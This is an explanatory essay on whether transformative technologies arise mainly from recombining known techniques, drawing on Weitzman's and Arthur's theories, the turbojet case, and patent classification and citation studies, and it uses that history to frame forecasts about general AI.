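# How Often Transformative Technologies Arise from Recombining Known Techniques, and What This Implies for General AI

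## What the question asks, and what counts as recombining known techniques

In the study of technology, recombination means making something new by joining techniques that already exist. The clock radio, for example, combined two products that shops already sold separately. The engineer Robert Thurston described invention this way in 1889, as did the economist Joseph Schumpeter in 1911, who wrote of "new combinations". Recombination has since become the standard account of innovation, and *Inventing Modern Invention* (Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2024) presents it as the canonical view. This account does not settle how often new technologies arise this way, or whether the few most transformative ones did.

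The question matters particularly to people who forecast artificial intelligence, because they disagree about how general AI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, will come about. Developers have improved today's systems largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and larger models with broadly the same methods. More scaling, along with new combinations of known techniques, may be enough to produce general AI, a result the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls "prosaic AGI". Or general AI may require an idea that nobody has had yet.

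Forecasters can extrapolate from spending and past performance if general AI will come from known methods, but not if it requires an idea that nobody has had, which could arrive next year or in forty years. The distinction also matters to AI safety researchers, who can run experiments only on methods that exist. Forecasters can't tell from AI alone whether known methods will be enough, because AI is a single, unfinished case. They therefore look at history to see how often important technologies came from recombining or enlarging what people already had.

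### The terms

Three of the terms come from the study of patents. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) treat each patented invention as a combination of technologies and ask what is new about it. A refinement improves an existing combination without adding a new one, such as reshaping a kettle's spout so that it doesn't drip. A new combination joins existing techniques in a way not seen before, such as putting wheels on a suitcase. A new component is a technique, material or principle that was not available before, such as the Teflon that made non-stick frying pans possible. Leeuw, Lobo and Strumsky call the arrival of new components "origination".

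A news item from the Santa Fe Institute, where several of these researchers work, explains the scheme by comparing inventions to phrases. A new component is a new word, a new combination is a new phrase made of old words, and a refinement leaves the phrase unchanged.

Strictly speaking, recombination covers only new combinations of known techniques. Writers who report that nearly all invention is "combinatorial" often also count refinements of existing combinations, which makes the share look larger. The two should be counted separately, because expecting general AI to come from a new combination of known methods is a bolder claim than expecting it to come from refining the current one.

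A conceptual breakthrough is an advance that needs a new principle or idea, not just more resources or a new arrangement of known parts. The microwave oven is one example. Earlier ovens surrounded food with hot air or hot metal, and improving them would never have led to heating food with radio waves. But the magnetron, which generates the waves, came from wartime radar. The microwave oven combined a new idea in cooking with an existing part, and many disputes over how to classify inventions begin with cases like this.

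A transformative technology changes a whole economy or field on the scale of steam power or electricity, which made light bulbs and telephones possible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, connect the term to what economists call general purpose technologies, which start with much room for improvement and end up with wide use, many applications and many side benefits for other industries. They note that nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy without being general purpose in this sense. They also place the agricultural and industrial revolutions a level above electricity or the internal combustion engine. Anyone who wants to count cases has to choose among these thresholds, and the highest leaves only those two revolutions.

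A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, and a reference class is the set of past cases someone has chosen as comparable. If a commuter's train ran late on 6 of the last 60 mornings, the base rate of lateness is 10 percent. But if it is snowing today, the commuter might look only at snowy mornings and find that the train ran late on 3 out of 4. Those mornings resemble today more closely, but there are only four of them. The same trade-off is more severe for general AI. There are millions of patents to count, but few of them resemble general AI, and perhaps only a few dozen technologies resemble it in importance.

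### Weitzman: more combinations than anyone can try

Two theories underlie most of the later evidence. The first is the economist Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), which tries to explain where new ideas come from in models of economic growth. Weitzman compared research to the work of an agricultural research station, where breeders cross existing plant varieties to get better ones. In his model, researchers cross old ideas in the same way, and the successful crosses become ideas that can be crossed again.

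The model has force because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of ideas. Each of N ideas can pair with N − 1 others, but N(N − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are N(N − 1)/2 distinct pairs. Doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 4,950 for a hundred ideas to 19,900 for two hundred.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay that explains the model, works through a case in which 1 percent of pairs are useful. The first hundred ideas yield about 49 new ones. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untried, and these yield 61 more ideas, for a total of 210. Continuing the calculation gives about 320 ideas after the third round, 600 after the fourth, 1,900 after the fifth and nearly 19,000 after the sixth. The growth looks like ordinary compound growth for several rounds, then accelerates sharply.

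Real economies have not behaved like the later rounds, and Weitzman's explanation is that someone has to test the combinations. Suppose a country's laboratories can test 5,000 pairs of ideas a year. With a hundred ideas, they can test every pair within the year. With a thousand ideas, there are 499,500 pairs, and the same laboratories would need a century. Past some point, the capacity to turn combinations into something usable limits progress, rather than the number of possible combinations. Society can buy more of that capacity, and *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) extends the model to make research spending a decision within it.

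Some historical evidence supports the idea that search is the hard part. Hartog and colleagues argue that as the number of possible combinations grows, inventors find it harder to search them, need longer training and depend more on teams. In American patents from 1856 to 1945, they find that radically new combinations took off in the 1920s, along with teamwork and industrial research laboratories, and that these laboratories produced a disproportionate share of the new combinations. Organizing the search better seems to have led to more novelty, much as Weitzman's model implies, although American education and industry were also changing in those decades.

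Another possible explanation for why growth has not exploded is that good combinations become harder to find. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) assumes that researchers can examine every possible recipe from a growing list of ingredients, so the number of recipes grows far faster than the number of pairs. But very good recipes are so rare in the model that the best one found improves only in proportion to the logarithm of the number tried. These two effects offset each other, producing steady exponential growth. In Weitzman's model, growth is instead limited by the resources available to examine combinations.

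Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) argue that recombination by itself could produce a transformation. In their model of the Industrial Revolution, people only combine or modify earlier goods, as they suppose people have done for at least 200,000 years. The model produces a very long period of slow change and then, with certainty, a sudden takeoff. This shows that the world can change abruptly without an abrupt change in how people invent. The model is much weaker as evidence about what happened in eighteenth-century Britain, because it assumes that inventors only combine and modify.

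### Arthur: known parts, new principles

The second theory comes from W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, who also puts combination at the center of invention. But he wanted to know what separates a radically new technology from an improved one, and he developed his answer in a 2007 paper and the 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*.

*The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) defines a technology as a means to fulfill a human purpose. Its parts are also technologies, with parts of their own, sometimes five or six layers down. Every technology also has a base principle, the central idea that makes it work, and every principle uses some phenomenon. Radar, for example, uses the phenomenon that radio waves bounce off metal, which they would do even if nobody had ever noticed. Its principle is to use the echo to find distant aircraft.

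Arthur calls a technology radically new if it achieves its purpose by a base principle that is new to that purpose. Laser printers qualify because they use light to paint an image onto a copier drum, whereas earlier line printers struck fixed characters onto paper. Arthur classes James Watt's steam engine as an improvement, because Watt added a new component, a separate condenser, to Thomas Newcomen's engine but kept the same principle. He adds that improvements can matter more to the economy than pure inventions do. Watt's engine is an awkward and important case for the study of transformative technologies, because it is the machine most closely associated with the Industrial Revolution and yet is not radically new by Arthur's definition.

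Inventors find new principles in two ways. Some start with a need that existing methods cannot meet and look for a principle that might meet it, usually borrowing one from another field. Others notice a phenomenon and see a use for it. The use of X-rays for medical imaging was apparent almost as soon as Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them. Penicillin took longer, since John Tyndall had noticed the mold's effect on bacteria in 1876, and André Gratia in the 1920s, before Alexander Fleming saw it in 1928 and proposed a use for it. Another thirteen years passed before a team of Oxford biochemists had a usable drug.

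In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from his book, Arthur considers penicillin as the obvious counterexample to his claim that every technology comes from earlier ones. He replies that the effect Fleming observed, a mold killing bacteria, became a therapy only through known processes for isolating, purifying and producing the active substance.

In Arthur's theory, inventors combine existing technologies and occasionally use them to capture a newly discovered phenomenon. *Does Technology Evolve?* (Arthur, 2009) explains why the theory needs the second process. If inventors had only rearranged what they had, they would still be working with flint and obsidian, which cannot be arranged into a magnetic resonance scanner. The scanner also required capturing the response of atomic nuclei to magnetic fields. A technology that captures a new phenomenon in this way becomes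 a building block for later inventors.

In Weitzman's theory, a field with plenty of ideas can keep advancing for as long as people can afford to test combinations. In Arthur's theory, the field may eventually need a phenomenon that nobody has captured, and spending more on combinations will not necessarily find one. Patent records are relevant to Weitzman's claim because they show combinations continuing to multiply while new components become rare. They are less useful for assessing Arthur's, because one captured phenomenon might matter more than a hundred thousand patents.

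### The turbojet, and the problem of description

Arthur's favorite example also shows why the question is hard to answer. In the 1920s aircraft designers knew that planes could fly faster in the thin air at high altitude, but piston engines had trouble drawing enough oxygen there, and propellers had less air to push against. In 1929 the British engineer Frank Whittle considered the alternatives: rockets, a rotating nozzle, a turbine driving a propeller, and a ducted fan, powered by a piston engine, that would push the plane with a jet of air. Each was borrowed from some other use. He then realized that a turbine could replace the piston engine in the ducted-fan design. The result was a gas turbine that drove its own compressor and pushed the aircraft with its exhaust.

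Whittle still needed a compressor with a higher pressure ratio than anyone had achieved, and in early tests the combustion chambers overheated and soot clogged the fuel vaporizers. According to Arthur, extending standard engineering was enough to solve these problems.

Was the turbojet a recombination of known techniques or a conceptual breakthrough? It depends on which description of it one picks.

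| Description of the turbojet | In use before? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A compressor, a combustion chamber, a turbine and a nozzle | Yes, in other machines | Known parts |
| A gas turbine that drives its own compressor and pushes with its exhaust | No | New combination |
| A way to power aircraft by a continuous jet instead of a propeller | Not as a practical aircraft engine | New principle for the purpose |
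| A mass thrown backward that pushes the engine forward | Yes, in rockets | Old phenomenon |

All four descriptions are true, and Arthur uses more than one of them without contradicting himself. He writes that the jet engine could not have existed without compressors and gas turbines. Elsewhere he writes that jet engines and lasers were "completely new" and did not branch off from anything. His list of radically novel technologies also includes the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, yet its inventor, Kary Mullis, said that "every step involved had been done already."

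Some researchers who count inventions settle by definition what counts as recombination. Verhoeven, Bakker and Veugelers (2015), in *Measuring technological novelty with patent-based indicators*, build on Arthur's work and open with the turbojet as a model of radical invention. But they define novelty in recombination as a new combination of components *and principles* to serve a purpose. Under that definition, Whittle's engine is a recombination, because reaction propulsion and gas turbines both existed. They also treat all technologies as recombinant by definition. This is a reasonable way to build a measure, but no result obtained with it could show that some inventions are not recombinations.

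Patent law divides the turbojet in another way, by component. Under American rules a patent covers one invention made of a few closely related technologies, so, as Youn and colleagues explain, nobody can patent a whole jet engine, only its many components. A study that counts patents therefore records the turbojet as many separate blades, seals and fuel systems, most of which will look like ordinary engineering. Whittle's idea about how to propel an airplane may not appear as a separate item.

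The fineness of the categories matters as well. Verhoeven and colleagues call a patent novel if it contains at least one pair of technology categories that no earlier patent had joined. Using an international system with about 8,000 categories, they find that roughly 7 percent of the inventions that join categories are novel. The American system has about 160,000, and with that one, they report, almost half of patents would count. Weitzman's formula shows why. Eight thousand categories make about 32 million possible pairs, and 160,000 make nearly 13 billion. When there are four hundred times as many pairs, far more of them will be empty, and an invention can fill an empty one without being especially original. (The two systems also differ in what they classify, so fineness may not account for the whole gap.)

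The counts are not arbitrary. *Sources of inventive novelty* compares the American system with a newer one designed to be more detailed, and finds the same broad pattern in both: most inventions refine or combine existing technologies, and very few contain previously unseen ones. The rarity of new components seems to hold when the categories change. The exact share of inventions that count as new combinations depends much more on the categories, so a forecaster should check what they were before applying a figure from one study to another.

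Arthur's level of description is probably the most useful one for the question about general AI. Nobody doubts that a future AI system will run on chips, use linear algebra and contain a lot of familiar software, so a forecaster would learn very little from finding that its parts are old. The forecaster wants to know whether somebody first has to think of a new way to achieve the purpose. Deciding that takes judgment. Arthur concedes that it is often debatable whether a principle is new to a purpose, and that which earlier technologies count as the "parents" of a new one is partly a matter of taste.

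### Scaling is something else

None of these categories quite fits an advance that comes from doing the same thing on a larger scale. Scaling adds no new component and joins no techniques that were previously separate. Pure scaling can resemble refinement, except that it leaves the design unchanged.

The enrichment of uranium during the Second World War shows how much this can accomplish. The builders of the first atomic bombs had to separate a rare form of uranium, U-235, from the common form, U-238. One method pushed uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Arthur notes that even under ideal conditions a single unit could enrich the uranium by a factor of only 1.0043. One unit, or even ten, would achieve little, but the factors multiply across units in a row, and the engineers planned to use thousands. A hundred units would multiply the ratio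 of U-235 to U-238 by about 1.5, and a thousand would multiply it by about 73.

Patent studies will tend to miss progress that comes from scaling. The codes that examiners assign record only what is new in an invention, and the two-thousandth copy of a diffusion unit contains nothing new. A history of technology based on patents could therefore badly understate the role of scaling, which is what AI forecasters most want to know about.

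In practice the categories mix. The uranium gas was highly corrosive and attacked the seals in the pumps and pipes, so the project needed seals made of a new material, Teflon. The engineers also ended up combining several separation methods, because no single one delivered the product. The project thus involved a new component, a new combination and an enormous increase in scale. The turbojet developed through a similar mixture over a longer period. According to Arthur (2008), Whittle's 1936 prototype had a few hundred parts, while its modern descendants have more than 22,000 and produce 40 to 50 times the power. Most of that power came from people who later added to Whittle's design and enlarged it, using the principle he had introduced.

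The atomic bomb project needed both the seals and the thousands of units, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it was scaling. It is more useful for a forecaster to ask what was still missing at a given date. By the late 1930s many physicists understood that a nuclear chain reaction could be a powerful source of energy, but they lacked separated uranium and the materials and money to produce it. In 1928 Whittle lacked the idea of using a compressor and a turbine to make a jet, as well as a good enough compressor. The idea had to come first, and engineers eventually produced a good enough compressor by extending standard engineering.

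## What patent classifications show about ordinary inventions

Historians can say what Whittle lacked in 1928 because many people have written about the jet engine. Nobody has written such histories for millions of ordinary inventions, such as better hinges and cheaper dyes, but many of their inventors patented them. The United States Patent and Trademark Office gives every patent one or more technology codes. By comparing each patent's codes with those on all earlier patents, researchers can count refinements, new combinations and new components.

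### How a patent gets its codes

An American patent contains a list of claims, which state in technical terms what the inventor can stop other people from copying. An examiner gives the patent one mandatory classification code for the most important claim, called the controlling claim, and can add any number of other codes. Because the codes cover only what is new, a patent on a better bicycle brake would have codes for the brake but none for the wheels.

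Each code has two parts, a class and a subclass. In 505/160, 505 is the class for superconductor technology, and 160 is the subclass for using superconductors above 30 kelvin to measure or test something. The system had 474 classes and about 161,000 complete codes when Youn and colleagues studied it.

If no existing code fits an invention, the patent office can create one. *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system* (Lafond and Kim, 2017) describes how examiners kept informal collections of related patents for their own searches, some of which the office later turned into official subclasses. Staff then add the new code to older patents where it applies. This reclassification lets researchers compare an 1850 patent with a 2000 patent using the same set of codes, but it also causes the most serious problem with their results.

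Inventors don't choose the classification codes for their own patents, so they can't make an invention look more original by picking unusual ones. Youn and colleagues say that examiners choose the codes, while Hartog and colleagues say that outside contractors do.

### Counting combinations

Youn and colleagues explain their method with five imaginary patents, whose codes are the letters A to E.

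| Year | Patent | Codes | Codes not seen before | New combination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | A | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | A, B | B | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | A, B | None | No |
| 2 | 4 | C, D, E | C, D, E | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | E | None | Yes |

The five patents use five different codes in four different combinations. Patent 3 has exactly the same codes as patent 2, so it counts as a refinement. The other four count as new combinations.

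Patent 5 counts as a new combination even though it introduces no new component and joins nothing together. Its only code, E, had already appeared on patent 4, but no earlier patent had E alone. A sixth patent with the codes C and D would also count, although patent 4 had already joined those two with E. Any list of codes that no earlier patent has used counts as a new combination, including a shortened version of an old list.

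Patents with a single code cannot distort the overall total much, because the roughly 161,000 codes can produce at most one single-code "combination" each, and the real records contain several million combinations. The shortened lists could distort the total more.

### Two centuries of American patents

Youn and colleagues applied this method to patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77 percent had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but that share fell steadily during the twentieth century and is now about 12 percent.

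The number of combinations grew in proportion to the number of patents. Youn and colleagues write this as ΔC = 0.6ΔP, where ΔP is the number of patents added over a period and ΔC is the number of combinations that appear for the first time. Of every thousand new patents, about 600 brought a new combination and 400 reused an old one. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, the 600 include patents that introduced a new code, so not all of them recombine known techniques.

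The numbers of patents, classification codes and combinations of codes grew at similar exponential rates until about 1870. After that, patents and combinations kept growing together, while growth in the number of codes slowed sharply. About 150,000 of the 161,000 codes had appeared by the late nineteenth century.

These figures give a rough upper limit on how often later inventors introduced new components. Only one patent can be the first to carry a given code, so the remaining 11,000 codes came from at most about 11,000 patents. The United States has granted around 10 million patents, more than half of them after 1980, so well under 1 percent of the patents granted since the late nineteenth century introduced a new code.

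Inventors needed so few new codes partly because the old ones stayed useful. Youn and colleagues found that 89 percent of all codes appeared on patents filed since 2000, and 99 percent never went more than seven years without being reused.

Many of the new combinations were modest. Joining two kinds of brake is a smaller step than joining a brake with a radio, and Youn and colleagues approximate this difference by checking whether all of a patent's codes belong to the same class. In about 44 percent of patents with more than one code, all the codes do. This share was about half before 1930, fell to about 30 percent in the decades after the Second World War, started rising around 1970, and is now about half again.

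Two members of that team, Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo, also developed a finer classification with Sander van der Leeuw. Their 2011 working paper sorts patents into four sources of novelty according to how new an invention's technological capabilities are, from reusing existing capabilities to originating new ones. It finds that origination plays a very limited role. *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention* (Strumsky and Lobo, 2015) also examines how much inventors combine and how much they originate.

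Lobo and Strumsky also wrote *Sources of inventive novelty* (2019), which compares the old American patent classification with the one that replaced it in 2013. The paper provides useful evidence that new components are rare, but that evidence is not fully independent, because both systems label the same patents and depend on people deciding when a technology deserves its own category.

### Why the studies disagree about trends

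The studies agree that new components are rare but disagree about whether inventors are relying more on reuse. Leeuw and colleagues find that reuse of existing capabilities rose steadily and recently overtook recombination as the source of most new patents. This is incompatible with a constant 60 percent of patents introducing a new combination. *Sources of inventive novelty* fits a constant share better, since it finds that refinements have not grown faster than other inventions.

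Different definitions could explain this conflict. The 60 percent figure depends on whether a patent's exact list of codes is new, while the 2011 scheme depends on whether the invention's capabilities are new. Suppose earlier patents have joined codes A with B, B with C, and A with C, and a new patent has all three. Its list is new, but a researcher who checked one pair at a time would find only reuse. Inventors use more of the possible pairs over the decades, so that researcher would see reuse rise even if the share of new lists stayed the same.

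Youn and colleagues also use "refinement" more broadly in their discussion than in their count. They count only patents that reuse an existing combination, but their discussion also includes reusing existing codes, which would cover far more than 40 percent of patents if taken literally.

Another weakness of counting exact lists is that longer lists are less likely to repeat. The 161,000 codes can form more than 50,000 times as many sets of three as pairs. The average number of codes on a patent has slowly increased for two centuries, and this alone should have made more of the lists new. Originality could therefore have declined even though the share of new lists stayed at 60 percent.

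In the Harvard Growth Lab study, Hartog and colleagues find that the share of patents with new combinations fell in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, then rose rapidly between 1920 and 1950. In another draft, they plot the share for detailed codes on a scale from 45 to 80 percent, which suggests large changes in a ratio that Youn and colleagues call "arguably invariant".

This disagreement more likely comes from how the two teams present their data than from their definitions, since both teams count a shortened version of an old list as new. Youn and colleagues plot the running total of combinations against the running total of patents, which smooths out changes. If half of the first two million patents brought new combinations and 70 percent of the next two million did, the overall share would rise only from 50 to 60 percent. Hartog and colleagues instead calculate the share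 separately for successive groups of patents. Their sample also differs somewhat because they leave out patents with inventors living abroad.

The 60/40 split is therefore better understood as a long-run average than as a law of invention. Youn and colleagues suggest that the constant ratio might reflect a nearly optimal balance between exploring new combinations and exploiting old ones. This is speculation, because their data don't measure the inventions' value.

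Hartog and colleagues also count new combinations of the 474 broad classes, which usually involve a bigger departure from earlier technology. These are much rarer, and the draft plots their share on a scale from 4 to 10 percent. A figure of several percent is therefore a better starting point than 60 percent for estimating how often inventors join distant fields. The share of new broad-class combinations began to fall in the 1950s, while new combinations of detailed codes became more common until at least the 1980s. Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, also finds that American patents have made fewer novel connections since the 1950s. Together with the growing share of patents whose codes all come from one class, these results suggest that inventors kept finding new combinations but increasingly looked for them among closely related technologies.

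### New codes on old patents

The patent office created a class for nanotechnology in 2004 and then placed some older patents in it. Lafond and Kim report that different studies date the first nanotechnology patent to 1975, 1978 and 1986, because the date depends on which older patents staff have reclassified. The class for artificial intelligence dates from 1998, but its oldest patent is from 1963. That patent describes an "adaptive neuron" and was originally in a class for electrical communications.

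The fabric class shows more clearly what can go wrong. The patent office created it in 1997 because it needed a more precise category for fabric patents, most of which came from a large class for miscellaneous materials. The oldest patent in the class is Charles Goodyear's from 1845, for applying rubber to woven cloth. A researcher who applies the modern classes to older patents will therefore record fabric as a new technology in 1845, although people had been making it for thousands of years.

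Lafond and Kim tested how much reclassification matters by using old records to count the main patent classes that existed at different times. The number grew roughly linearly, by about 2.4 a year. When they instead applied modern classes to old patents, most classes seemed to appear in the nineteenth century, and then growth slowed. This slowdown closely resembles the one Youn and colleagues found in technology codes. Lafond and Kim could reproduce both the steady growth and the apparent slowdown with a simple model in which classes grow and sometimes split, so the apparent burst of nineteenth-century novelty may come largely from later reclassification.

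Their evidence is inconclusive because they counted main classes, not the far more numerous subclasses. There may have been a real slowdown after 1870, but the early patent records would exaggerate it even without reclassification. The patent system began with no patents, and inventors rushed to patent technologies that people were already using, so many old techniques entered the records as new.

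The evidence that new components are rare is stronger than the evidence for the date of the slowdown. Even in the historical counts, the number of classes increased by only about 30 percent when the number of patents doubled. *Combinational inventions* adds some anecdotal support, with European Patent Office examiners reporting that they rarely see groundbreaking discoveries of unknown technologies.

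### Codes are not ideas

The patent office creates codes to help people search patents and to organize its own work, which can have little to do with originality. In 1868 it increased the number of classes from 22 to 36, partly to divide the work more evenly among examiners. Sewing machines got their own class because so many inventors were working on them. The office later broke up a huge class for organic chemistry, in part because some of its subclasses had become too large to search.

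The principles of classification have also changed. Nineteenth-century officials sorted inventions by the industry that used them, so a device for cooling beer and one for cooling milk went into different classes. Modern officials mostly sort by function and would put both under heat exchange. Lafond and Kim mention a subclass for dispensing liquids that contains both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser. Sorting this way helps examiners find similar mechanisms, but an invention based on a new principle could receive an old code, and several new codes could be created for a crowded field of familiar inventions.

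A more general reason for caution is that statistical results about patents change with the classification system a researcher chooses. Billington found this in *That's classified! Inventing a new patent taxonomy* after using machine learning to build a new classification.

Still, the codes contain information about originality. Hartog and colleagues compared their results with a separate list of breakthrough patents, whose text differs greatly from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. These patents were 84 percent more likely than others to have a new combination of broad classes and 66 percent more likely to have one of detailed codes. Differences this large would be unlikely if the codes were entirely arbitrary.

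Classification codes may be least reliable for the most important inventions. Lafond and Kim found that 40 percent of the patents granted in 1976 had moved to a different main class by 2015. Among patents granted since 1976, those that changed class received an average of 24 citations from later patents, compared with 10 for the rest. The difference shrank but generally remained when they compared patents from the same year and original class. The data don't show whether this is because important inventions don't fit the categories available when they appear, or because busy fields produce more citations and also force the patent office to reorganize its classes more often.

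### What the patent records leave out

The Wright brothers' 1906 patent, titled "flying machine", protects a method of controlling an aircraft's direction and altitude. As with the jet engine, nobody could patent the whole airplane, so a researcher searching the codes will find only one of its components. Youn and colleagues could label the control method correctly in their count without establishing whether the airplane was a new combination or a conceptual breakthrough.

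The patent for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources, covers an obvious breakthrough, and its 24 classification codes describe in detail what was new. But 20 of those codes belong to a single class, and the patent counts as a broad combination only because the other four belong to other classes. Someone who saw only the codes might mistake the invention for a specialized improvement in an established field.

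Some of the most important new ideas never appear in patents, which is a major gap for anyone testing Arthur's theory. Inventors can patent useful devices and processes, but not natural phenomena. Röntgen chose not to patent his work on X-rays, so patent records reflect the discovery only through equipment that others later built.

The count also gives every patent equal weight, so recombinant DNA counts as much as a slightly better bottle cap. Youn and colleagues state that their research is "silent on the quality of invention". Their results are good evidence that ordinary inventors rarely need a new component. But a fraction of 1 percent of several million patents is still thousands of inventions, and these could include a large share of the ones that transformed an industry. To find out, researchers need a way to tell which patents influenced later work.

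## What citations show about influential patents and papers

The usual way to find out which patents influenced later work is to count how many later patents cite them. A patent lists earlier inventions related to its own, much as a scientific paper lists its references, so an invention that many people built on should collect many citations. Researchers can count citations for millions of patents and papers, including the ones everybody has forgotten, and then check whether the most cited ones combined known techniques in more unusual ways than the rest. (The economist Robin Hanson has used citations in a similar way to judge progress in AI.)

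A patent that combines technologies in a new way is more likely than others to become very highly cited, but most very highly cited patents contain no such combination.

### How well citations measure influence

American patents have listed citations consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956 and had only ten by 2018. Partly for this reason, *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure based on the text of patents. The paper also mentions a patent for a "method of swinging on a swing", which the patent office granted to a five-year-old in 2002. By 2018 that patent had eleven citations, one more than Bell's, including some from patents on proteins that bind to DNA.

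Patent examiners added many of those citations. *Prediction of Emerging Technologies Based on Analysis of the U.S. Patent Citation Network* (2012) explains that examiners and lawyers commonly search for related inventions and insert the ones they find. A citation therefore doesn't show that the inventor knew of the earlier work. Scientists choose the references in their own papers, but they sometimes cite a paper only to point out its mistakes.

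Citations can also give credit to the wrong invention. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that a new approach often needs much refinement before it succeeds, so the heavily cited patent may belong to someone who improved the idea rather than to whoever first had it. If eighteenth-century engineers had kept citation records, Watt's steam engine, which improved on Newcomen's, might have looked much more important than the original.

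Some of these errors average out over thousands of patents, but others don't. Old patents have had more time to collect citations, and inventors in crowded fields have more patents to cite. Careful studies therefore compare patents of the same age in the same field and count citations only for a fixed number of years.

### Unfamiliar combinations fail more often and occasionally succeed spectacularly

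The best-known early result comes from Lee Fleming's *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (2001). Fleming treated the technology codes on a patent as its components, then measured how often and how recently earlier inventors had used the same combination. According to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), patents with less familiar combinations received fewer citations on average, but their citation counts varied more.

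Inventions that combine unfamiliar elements can receive fewer citations on average and still include the most-cited inventions. Suppose ten inventions with familiar combinations receive 5 citations each. Of ten inventions with unfamiliar combinations, nine receive 1 citation each and the tenth receives 31. The unfamiliar group averages only 4 citations, but it includes the most-cited invention of the twenty. Familiar combinations are therefore the better choice for an inventor who wants a reliable success, but unfamiliar ones deserve more attention from someone looking for the origins of major technologies.

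Fleming's sample of 17,264 American patents was small by later standards. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes the evidence for the recombination view as limited and often inconclusive, despite the view's well-developed mathematics.

Verhoeven and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They assembled about 5.3 million inventions from 1980 to 2011 and counted seven years of citations for the 3.6 million filed by 2003. They looked for three forms of novelty, which they illustrated with the "oncomouse", a mouse that Harvard researchers genetically altered in the 1980s to make it prone to cancer.

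Novelty in recombination requires a new pair of technology categories. The oncomouse patent belongs to eight categories, which make 28 pairs. Four of those pairs were new, including one that joined new breeds of animals with genetic engineering. Novelty in technological origins means that a patent cites patents from a category that no earlier patent in its own category had cited. The oncomouse patent did this in 10 of its 64 possible connections. Novelty in scientific origins applies the same test to the scientific papers a patent cites, and 21 of the oncomouse patent's 40 connections were new.

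Two checks suggest that the indicators measure novelty. Of 196 inventions that won an award from *R&D Magazine*, 43 percent showed at least one form of novelty, compared with 14 percent of the whole comparison sample. Of 390 applications that the European Patent Office refused because they weren't new or inventive enough, only 19 applications showed any, about a quarter of the number expected.

Verhoeven and colleagues largely confirmed Fleming's result. After adjusting for differences such as field, year and the number of categories, they found that patents with a new pair of categories received about 9 percent fewer citations than others, and their citation counts varied more. Patents with all three forms of novelty were the exception, receiving about 5 percent more citations than patents with none.

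The differences are larger among the most heavily cited patents. The next table covers the roughly 0.5 percent of all patents with citation counts at least five standard deviations above the average for their category and year.

| Form of novelty | Share of all patents | Share of the extreme successes | Chance of extreme success | Odds after adjustment, compared with patents without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
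| New pair of categories | 7% | 22% | 2% | 1.3 times |
| New technological origins | 25% | 56% | 1% | 1.3 times |
| New scientific origins | 1.7% | 12% | 4% | 1.5 times |
| All three | 0.3% | 5% | 8% | 2.3 times |

In the study, a patent with all three forms of novelty had an 8 percent chance of extreme success, about fifteen times the average. But such patents are so rare that they account for only 5 percent of the extreme successes. About 78 percent of the extreme successes had no new pair of categories. However, 59 percent had at least one of the three forms of novelty, usually new technological origins, compared with 26 percent of all patents.

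The adjustment also reduces the advantage from fifteen times to 2.3 times the odds. Much of the raw gap comes from patents in certain fields and years, or from patents with many categories and references, which have more chances to make a new connection. The adjusted figure could be too low, because Verhoeven and colleagues also adjust for the number of patent applications per invention, and companies tend to apply in more countries when they think an invention is valuable.

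### How researchers score a pairing as unusual

Verhoeven and colleagues check only whether a pair of codes is new. Other researchers measure how surprising the pair is, given how often inventors use each code. In *Technological novelty profile and invention's future impact*, Kim, Cerigo and colleagues (2016) compare how often two codes appear together with how often they would be expected to if all the codes were shuffled among the patents at random.

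Kim and colleagues work through an example in which there are 40 patents and a new patent combines codes A and B for the first time. Counting the new patent, A appears on 20 of the 41 patents and B on 16. If the codes were shuffled randomly, they would appear together on 20 × 16 / 41 = 7.8 patents on average, but they actually appear together only on the new one.

Kim and colleagues judge whether that gap is large by dividing it by the standard deviation, which measures how much the number would vary from one random shuffle to the next. The standard deviation here is 1.58, so the result, called a z-score, is (1 − 7.8) / 1.58 = −4.3. A negative score means that inventors have joined the two codes less often than chance would predict, and −4.3 is very unusual. The table compares this score with those of two other pairs that the new patent might have had instead.

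| Pair on the new patent | Patents with both codes | Number expected by chance | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 7.8 | −4.3 |
| B and E | 11 | 6.2 | +3.1 |
| A and D | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Inventors often use B and E together, so that pair counts as conventional. Nobody had joined A and D, the pair in the last row, before either, but it doesn't count as unusual because D is so rare that one joint appearance is about what chance would produce.

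Kim and colleagues scored the pairs of classification codes on American patents from 1836 to 2014, using broad classes and subclasses because nearly all of the most detailed codes are too rare for the method to work. For patents from 1976 to 2001, they defined a "hit" as one in the top 5 percent by citations over five years. A patent with several codes has several pairs, so they used its median score to measure how conventional most of the invention is and its lowest score to identify its most unusual pairing.

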